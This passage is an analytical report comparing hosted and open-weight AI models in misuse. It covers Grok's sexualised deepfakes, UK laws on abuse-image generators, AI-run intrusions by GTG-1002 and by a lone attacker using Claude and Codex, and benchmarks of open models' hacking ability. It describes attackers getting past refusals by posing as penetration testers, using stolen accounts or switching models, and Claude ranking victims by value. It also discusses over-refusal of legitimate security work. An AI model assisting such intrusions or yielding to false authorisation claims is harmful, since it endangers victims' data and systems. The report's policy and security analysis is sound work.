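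Governments reacted quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. In 2025 the UK Parliament had made it an offence to create, or ask for, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, but ministers had not brought it into force. *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiggin, credits the Grok controversy with prompting ministers to act. A minister signed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February.

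X changed Grok before any of these legal measures could take effect. On 9 January it limited Grok's image replies to paying subscribers, although people could still use the separate Grok app. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after these changes and found that it still sometimes made sexualised pictures, even when they told it the person had not consented.

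X's central control over the product reduced the harm only after the company decided to use it. X could change the product for millions of users within a day, but it had chosen to launch the feature with weak limits and took about two weeks to announce a block for everyone.

### Cleaning the data and removing the models

Developers can remove abusive images from the data before training. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images, included more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Stability AI and others had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion. LAION, the German organisation behind it, withdrew the list and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version.

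Removing abuse images from training data is worthwhile if only because it keeps future models from being trained on records of real abuse. It offers weaker protection against new abuse images, because a model can still combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about adult nudity. Removing nudity as well gives stronger protection. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in late 2022, but many users complained and stayed with the older version. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model on the kinds of images that were removed.

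Download sites can remove models that developers regret releasing or that users have adapted for abuse. The company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people's copies remained available. In May 2025, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. As with text models, removal mainly hinders casual users.

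### Apps, app stores and image matching

IWF reports that single applications now combine functions that used to require several tools, so users can make abusive images without technical expertise. These apps are also easier to act against, since they need customers, payments and often a place in an app store. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could produce fake nudes. Both companies removed some of them after the group contacted them. The apps had passed the stores' review, so the stores could have rejected them then. An operator can still move to a website, but loses the store's search results and payment system.

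Other controls apply to the images. On 16 November 2026, the UK government announced codes under which pornography sites must use hash matching, which compares files with a database of known illegal material. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) says the codes also tell services to ban users who share abuse material and keep them from returning. Hash matching works the same way whether an image came from Grok, a private copy of Stable Diffusion or a camera. However, a newly generated image is not in the database until someone finds and adds it, and generators make new images very cheaply.

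The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in the UK on 29 April, adds duties for online services. According to UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026), platforms must remove intimate images shared without consent, and copies of them, within 48 hours of a valid report, and chatbots such as Grok must protect users from illegal content.

### The UK offences for tools built for abuse

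The same Act creates two offences aimed at the tools, one covering generators of child sexual abuse images and the other covering generators of fake intimate images, such as nudification apps. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that both apply to companies as well as individuals.

| | Child sexual abuse image generators | Fake intimate image generators |
|---|---|---|
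| Conduct covered | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply | Making, adapting, supplying or offering to supply, but not possessing |
| Purpose of the tool | Someone made or adapted it to create such images or help create them | A reasonable person would consider that the maker or supplier intended this use |
| Main defence | The person did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the tool was (for possession and supply) | The person took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
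| Maximum sentence | Five years | Three years |
| Status | Not in force as of 25 August 2026 | In force since 29 June 2026 |

DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police, explains that only part of the Act took effect on 29 June and that ministers must bring the rest into force through further regulations. On 25 August, the official text of the Act still marked the offence for child abuse image generators as "prospective". In October, InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), relaying a Guardian story, described such models as already banned. Parliament had passed the ban by then, but that alone did not bring it into force. Making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal in the UK.

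Police can already apply the offence to nudification tools, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives them guidance on it.

Both offences define a "thing" to include a program, electronic information or a service, so they can cover open and hosted models alike, whether a LoRA file on a home computer or an app on a company's servers. The possession offence matters most for downloaded tools, which no provider monitors. If police find such a tool on a seized computer, they could bring a charge without proving that the owner made any images with it.

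The offence would not cover most general-purpose models. An unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion would probably fall outside the definition because its developers did not make it to produce child abuse images, but a version trained on abuse photographs would be covered. Hosting sites are also protected if they did not know what a user had uploaded and remove it promptly after finding out. Sites therefore have a reason to act on reports but little reason to search for such material themselves.

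The defence for nudification tools favours providers that keep control of their product. A hosted service can cite filters, monitoring and bans as reasonable steps, while a developer who publishes weights has fewer steps to cite. The offence applies less clearly to a general chatbot that can also undress people in images, because a court would have to decide whether a reasonable person would regard it as a tool for that use.

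Criminal law is also limited by national borders. In October 2026, a US appeals court ruled in Anderegg's case that the First Amendment protects privately possessing AI-generated abuse images at home if they depict no real person. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, contrasts this with UK law, which has no equivalent protection. The US ruling does not cover images of real children or images that leave the home, but a US law against possessing the generator might face a similar challenge.

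### Convenience and reach

The Grok case weakens the assumption that hosted models are safer than open ones. People had been able to make fake nudes with open models for more than three years, but Grok required no setup and posted each picture where others would see it. For someone acting on an impulse to humiliate a classmate or a stranger, those two changes probably matter more than whether the weights are public. Limits on hosted products, app stores and public posting are likely to stop many such people, because few of them would install an image generator to get around a block.

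A committed offender who collects child abuse images will find a downloaded model more attractive than a public chatbot, because it is private and can be trained on illegal photographs. A few hours of setup are a small obstacle. Laws against possessing tools for making such images, together with ordinary police work, are more likely to reach this person than refusals on a hosted service.

No one knows which group produces more images. Researchers could count Grok's output because it was public, but images made on a home computer may never be discovered.

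## Break-ins carried out with hosted frontier models

Breaking into a company's network takes more skill than making a fake image, so break-ins are a better test of whether serious attackers depend on hosted frontier models. Two cases left enough evidence to examine closely. In September 2025, hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. In the first half of 2026, a man with little technical skill used Claude and OpenAI's Codex to break into at least 14 companies. The open-weight models of the time would probably have worked less well for these attackers, but those of late 2026 would probably be good enough for both campaigns.

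### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. China's Foreign Ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

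The hackers used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands on a computer. They built a framework around it that divided each attack into small technical tasks, gave the tasks to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. A person chose the target, and Claude looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. Once a person had approved the next step, Claude broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

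Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work of the attacks. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic also estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The hackers still had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery.

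The hackers claimed to work for security companies doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted affected organisations and the authorities. It later improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on systems to detect automated attacks earlier.

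Anthropic could warn victims because the attack had passed through its servers, but the warnings came after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers had handed their access to other teams, and banning a Claude account does not remove an intruder who is already inside a network.

### Which claims outsiders doubted

Much of the criticism concerned how much Claude had added. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same intruder. He also said that existing tools could detect the techniques it described. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really accelerated and how often people had stepped in.

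CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports Jacob Klein's response to some of these points. Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. He also said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the same attacks would have taken a team of about ten people without AI.

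The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures the share of the labour that Claude did. It does not show that the hackers achieved anything they could not have done without Claude, and they relied mostly on open-source security tools. A state intelligence service can presumably find ten skilled people. Claude mainly helped a group like this attack more targets with fewer staff.

Anthropic also overstated the attack's speed at first. A day after publication, it corrected "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

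The case for blaming China is harder for outsiders to check. Klein cited similarities to earlier Chinese operations and a choice of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed inactive on a Chinese holiday. He said there was other evidence he couldn't reveal.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at the network company Cisco, thought it odd that a Chinese state group with access to private models would use an American company's model, where it was likely to be detected. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be noticed. A simpler possibility is that Claude was better at the work than the models they could run themselves.

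TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports a different objection from Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Seven months later, another attacker's logs showed that getting this kind of help from a model could be easy.

### One attacker and 14 companies

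In June 2026, a man whose server had been hacked asked the security research group OALABS for help. The intruder had been using the server to attack other organisations. Before cleaning the server, the owner downloaded the intruder's working files, including complete records of sessions with Claude Code and Codex.

OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 of these sessions. The sessions and other files document break-ins at at least 14 companies. The attacker mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, but also used GPT-5.2 through Codex.

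In all those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one, or about one flag per hundred sessions. The attacker presented his work as authorised security testing and usually got past the few objections he met. The logs might not show alerts raised inside Anthropic or OpenAI, but it was the server's owner who brought the case to light.

Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that most of the flags came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. He eventually got suggestions anyway, including extortion and selling the data. The logs contain no confirmation that he made any money.

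The attacker often gave Claude only a vague instruction and let it find the exposed services, identify possible flaws and write the code to exploit them. He did little to protect his own identity, and asked Claude to edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. The researchers believe he is a young man living in Addis Ababa.

He appears to have gained more from AI than the espionage group did, because Claude supplied skills he seemed to lack. The logs cannot show how many of the 14 companies he could have entered with ready-made hacking tools. But they are evidence against much of Tentler's objection, because they show that the attacker needed no special ability to get help from the models.

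The attacker hadn't opened the Claude account he was using, either. He had copied a Claude installation from a software developer's server. The developer had used it for months on website design and other harmless projects, so an identity check when the account was opened would have found a genuine developer. The attacker's files also contained other stolen installations.

### Testers and attackers make the same requests

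Companies pay specialists to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. A criminal and a tester under contract could both ask a model to check whether a company's server has a recently published flaw and to prove that someone could exploit it. The model's answer would be equally useful to both. OALABS Research observes that often the only difference between a penetration test and a ransomware attack is "who pays for the report".

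In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that nobody can distinguish legitimate security work from crime without knowing the context and the user's intent. One of the OALABS researchers doubts that even people can reliably make that distinction. He opposes stricter refusals because models already block a lot of legitimate security work.

Blocking more requests would affect defenders. OALABS set off several policy violations while using Claude to build a tool for reading the attacker's logs. In July 2026, the security newsletter tl;dr sec reported a similar problem at Hugging Face. Claude refused to analyse the logs of an attack that staff were investigating, so they switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

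A provider can judge a request better if it knows who the customer is, and vetted access programmes depend on this knowledge. However, the OALABS attacker was using somebody else's account, so a new identity check before risky work would have been harder for him to pass than a check at sign-up.

The choice of targets can reveal more about whether a security test is genuine. A genuine test covers an agreed set of systems, with permission from someone who has authority over them. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, studied records that attackers and security researchers had accidentally left exposed online. In one project that looked legitimate, the user had listed which systems a company allowed people to test for rewards and which were off limits. In another, the operator had a list of 9,180 internet hosts with no common owner, industry or country, and collected data from 54 of them.

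A written list of permitted systems is easy to fake, and Talos found that models often accepted unsupported claims of permission. Stronger evidence would be proof that the customer controls the target's web domain, or confirmation from the company that ordered the test. Such checks would slow down honest testers, so they make more sense before a model attacks a live system than before it explains a flaw.

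A user's actions over several hours or days also help distinguish a tester from an attacker. A tester normally stops after showing that a weakness is real, then writes a report. An attacker is more likely to copy whole databases, try stolen passwords on other companies' systems and ask what the data would sell for. The OALABS attacker asked for such estimates, and Claude ranked his victims by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine".

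The drawback of monitoring behaviour is the delay. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2026, criminals used one stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Monitoring has to stop such an attack automatically, because a ten-day investigation can only limit what happens afterwards.

### The latest threat reports

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and warns that they are not typical. Four of them involved long campaigns against many organisations.

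| Attackers | Targets | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A suspected Russian state espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including emails from diplomats and drone-part makers |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment | Technology providers, an airline, an energy company and others | Took more than a terabyte from one technology provider |
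| Chinese-speaking operators, two of them identified as undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Took student and citizen records, and found previously unknown flaws in a security product |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media outlets | Got inside at least 14 of them |

Anthropic concludes that the method from the 2025 espionage campaign has spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Frameworks that anyone can download now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 had to build, so a newcomer in 2026 could skip much of the work that Klein had called the hardest part of the operation.

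The attackers all relied on the company's hosted Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which are more capable and have stronger safeguards against harmful cyber work. Those safeguards may have worked, or some misuse may have gone undetected.

Attackers valued access to Claude. For a month, the activist used only stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software, which made the traffic look as if it came from the keys' owners. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

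In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein studied a broader set of accounts that Anthropic had banned. They question the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication, or the number of techniques used, is a good guide to the danger. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the study covered 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make malware or other attack tools.

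OpenAI's most recent reports are about other kinds of misuse. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, which others could use to train their own models. On 8 October, the company said it had banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda operations.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines observations of Gemini with findings from Mandiant, Google's security business, which investigates break-ins for other companies. Google says the report includes the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw before the software's maker has a fix. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google found it first and may have prevented the attack. A later report, which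 Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page lists as *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools.

### What providers cannot see

An AI company can only report misuse that it detects among its own users. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in 2025, when it said it could see only how the hackers used Claude. If another group had run the same campaign on a private copy of an open-weight model, no provider would have had anything to report. Published cases therefore over-represent hosted models, and counting them does not reveal what share of AI-assisted break-ins involves each kind of model.

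Even when a provider finds an operation, it may see only a small part of it. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that attackers were increasingly using several models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) added that they may use different models at different stages of an operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda campaign whose operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to produce the campaign's content.

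Logs recovered from attackers' own computers avoid part of this problem, because no AI company had to detect the user first. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study mostly used closed models. Together with the OALABS case, this suggests that the preference for hosted models is not just a result of who publishes reports.

But the Talos sample is skewed too, because the researchers looked for traces left by popular tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, and could study only attackers careless enough to expose their files. A skilled group running an open-weight model on well-protected servers would probably be missing from both kinds of evidence.

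### Could the attackers have used an open model?

Talos observed displacement by a Spanish-speaking attacker who was looking for weaknesses in small apps that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When one model refused, he switched to an uncensored one, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an app's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users. A model's refusal may therefore not protect the victim if the attacker can switch to another model. These were small apps, though, and a long intrusion into a well-defended network requires a more capable replacement model.

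The espionage group could probably have partly replaced Claude with an open-weight model available in September 2025. The group's framework ran mostly on open-source tools, and it had people who could check the results and take over when the model failed. A weaker model would have made more mistakes, and Claude's mistakes already required careful checking. The group could probably still have broken into some of its targets, but with more staff or fewer attacks at once.

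That disadvantage had probably disappeared by late 2026. AISI estimates that open models lag hosted ones by four to seven months, which would put them at the level of September 2025's hosted models between January and April 2026. The estimate comes from tests rather than real campaigns, but even if the true lag were several months longer, open models would have reached that level by late 2026.

It is harder to judge whether the OALABS attacker could have carried out the same attacks with an open-weight model in early 2026. The closest substitute was Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January. Uren cites an independent evaluation that found it competitive with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at finding and exploiting flaws. One of the OALABS researchers thought a model such as Kimi could probably have reproduced the attacks.

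That may be too confident for this attacker. Uren also writes that open-weight models mainly speed up the work of experts, and that attackers can't simply tell them to run a whole campaign. This man relied on the model for expertise. With Kimi 2.5, he might have broken into the easier targets and got stuck on others, because he would have been less able than an expert to notice and correct its errors.

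By June 2026, Uren thought he could easily automate as much with something like Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that can run on a user's own computer. This was an expert's opinion rather than an experimental result, but it fits AISI's estimate, which would put open models level with Opus 4.5 between late March and late June. The conclusion is even more likely to hold for the newer open models available by late 2026.

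These cases suggest that less skilled attackers may need frontier models more than advanced attackers do. Talos found that skilled hackers got much more out of AI than novices did, but skilled hackers can also make up for a weaker model's mistakes. The man in the OALABS case was less able to do this. A safeguard that pushes attackers towards weaker models may therefore do more to stop someone like him than to stop a state intelligence service, at least until the weaker models catch up.

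Switching to a private model could also change who discovers an attack. The OALABS case might still have been discovered in much the same way, because the server's owner found the intruder and the session records were on the server. Anthropic's monitoring detected the espionage campaign, but if the hackers had run a model on their own machines, the victims would have had to notice the break-ins themselves.

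## How far open-weight models trail in cyberattack capability

An attacker can replace Claude with a private model only if the private model is good enough. Several organisations tested this in 2026 by giving open-weight and hosted models the same hacking tasks. They then worked out the capability gap, which is how much earlier a hosted model had reached the open model's level. Most estimates put the best open models four to seven months behind. By the end of the year, one open-weight model could break into some simulated company networks about as often as Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June.

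### AISI's tests in July 2026

AISI's July study compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier hosted ones. Each was a contender for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as finding software flaws, attacking websites or cryptography. It graded the tasks by the experience a person would typically need. Eighteen required a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required ten years or more. A model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, so the limit capped how long it could work.

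At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hosted models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The models also attacked "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step simulated company network. AISI averaged the results of 10 attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they couldn't carry out such a long plan.

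V4-Pro did worse on the long attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hosted models at hacking even when new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best hosted models by more than seven months on this task. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months excludes this result, so it describes the leading open model better than open models in general.

Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed by six to ten months in AISI's internal tests. The gap had therefore narrowed by two or three months, even though hosted models were improving quickly.

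### What an attack costs

At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. AISI also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for V4-Pro.

An attacker can make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If a model had one chance in ten of completing an attack, ten independent attempts would give it about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But extra attempts help little if a model always gets stuck at the same step, and in a real network each failure might alert the defenders.

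Running a private copy could cost more than these prices suggest. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has.

### Kimi K3 and the leading US models

AISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates models for the US government. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

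The two agencies used "The Last Ones" again and added ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack, starting with a crash and ending with arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The table's exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

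| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best hosted models had done so in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone gave it initial access. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The ExploitBench result is firmer evidence of a gap, because the leading models achieved code execution on about half of the flaws and Kimi K3 on none.

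Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers switched off the US models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. An attacker who couldn't get past those safeguards would see a much smaller gap, and might even find Kimi K3 more useful.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, training one model on another's outputs, could explain why Kimi K3 did better on general tests than on hacking. If Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, as a US official has alleged, the training data would have contained little advanced hacking, because Anthropic's classifiers block those requests. Safeguards on a hosted model would then slow the spread of its hacking skills to models trained on its outputs, as well as prevent some direct misuse.

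This explanation is unproven, and another Chinese developer, Z.ai, soon made up much of the difference with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4 percent, more than double its predecessor's. Z.ai had not trained a new base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company attributed the whole improvement to post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product.

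### Why estimates range from three months to seven

The estimated lag for GLM-5.2 alone ranges from just over three months to almost seven. The shortest estimate comes from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which matches each open model with the earliest hosted model that had the same score on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 itself and named the hosted models closest to it in general ability and in hacking.

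| What the test measured | Hosted model at a similar level | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| General ability, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Hacking, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Long network attack, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The two estimates of the lag in general ability differ by more than two months, so the choice of test can affect the measured lag as much as the kind of skill tested.

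The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months in general ability since January. In October, it put the gap in hacking at six to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases that estimate on GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability.

Besides measuring different abilities, the two estimates cover different open models, because Z.ai did not release GLM-5.3 until August.

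Open models also tend to trail by less on public tests, perhaps because developers can train for questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on those with private questions.

GLM-5.3's results show that a single benchmark can mislead. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about software flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent that ChinaTechNews reports for Mythos 5. But AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that when the security research firm Irregular gave it 13 multi-stage attacks, it completed only three even once. That was Irregular's best result for an open model, but it still trailed the leading models.

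A gap in months also does not show how much more capable the hosted models are. The four-month gap that Epoch AI found in general ability corresponded to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If hosted models improved faster, a four-month gap would mean a larger difference in capability.

### What the hacking tests leave out

AISI did little to adapt the open models to its tests and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. An attacker could write better instructions, give the model better tools or train it further. GLM-5.3 shows how much post-training can add to the same base model, though few attackers have Z.ai's expertise and computing power.

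Token limits can also hide ability. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3-Codex retried its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work. When AISI reran its comparison with a limit of 50 million tokens and its full set of 96 short tasks, the open models still matched the same hosted ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that performance in the network attack was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. A well-funded attacker might therefore get more out of either kind of model than these tests suggest.

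"The Last Ones" is a simulated network with a route deliberately built in for the attacker and no defensive software or staff trying to stop an intrusion. Success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended company. The lack of defenses could also hide part of the gap if weaker models make more of the mistakes that would set off alarms in a real network. AISI has few such simulations, so it gives these results less weight than those from the short tasks.

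The institute also warns against applying its result to skills other than hacking. Applying it to biology is a particular problem because a model's usefulness there depends partly on what a person can do with its advice in a laboratory. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore includes tests of whether people without scientific training could write workable laboratory instructions with AI's help.

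The separate evidence on open models and biology is thin. The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading hosted models on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the US comparison models. These results are stronger evidence of weak safeguards than of an ability to help someone make a weapon.

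### How long defenders had after Mythos Preview

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best hosted models can use the delay to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get an open model of similar ability. Adding the gap to a hosted model's release date gives an estimate of when that time will run out.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to selected defenders. If the gap remains four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar ability would appear between 7 August and 7 November 2026.

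AISI did not make this forecast itself. It said its July result was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, three weeks before the window opened, and the model clearly fell short. It completed "The Last Ones" once, while a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

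GLM-5.3 arrived a week into the window, with mixed results. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but CAISI separately rated it the most capable open model at hacking.

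Anthropic's own results, as described in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026), suggest that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview without fully matching it. Epoch's October estimate is less favourable to the open model. A lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, at its release, level with the frontier models of January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

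Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, is a clearer match, at least in network attacks. Moonshot launched it in October and published the weights in November. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with the June version of Mythos on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones.

One of these networks, "Doing Life", represents a small company with antivirus software on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the models started outside the network without a password. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts, and Mythos 5 came close but never succeeded. The samples are too small to show which model is better. Each successful attack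 with Kimi cost about $42, and AISI did not have to jailbreak or modify Kimi, which refused no requests.

Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months behind Mythos 5. Anyone who wanted a private copy had to wait a little longer for the weights. A model that performs as well as Mythos 5 has probably also reached the level of Mythos Preview, but Faisal notes that the comparison did not cover exploit development.

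A forecast that added four to seven months would have worked well for Mythos Preview, because Kimi K3.1 Pro launched inside that window and its weights came out near the end of it. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the method will work again, since the next gap depends on how quickly Chinese developers progress and whether they keep publishing their best models.

### Whether the extra months helped

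Defenders whom Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview used the head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But users aren't protected until the fixes reach them, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

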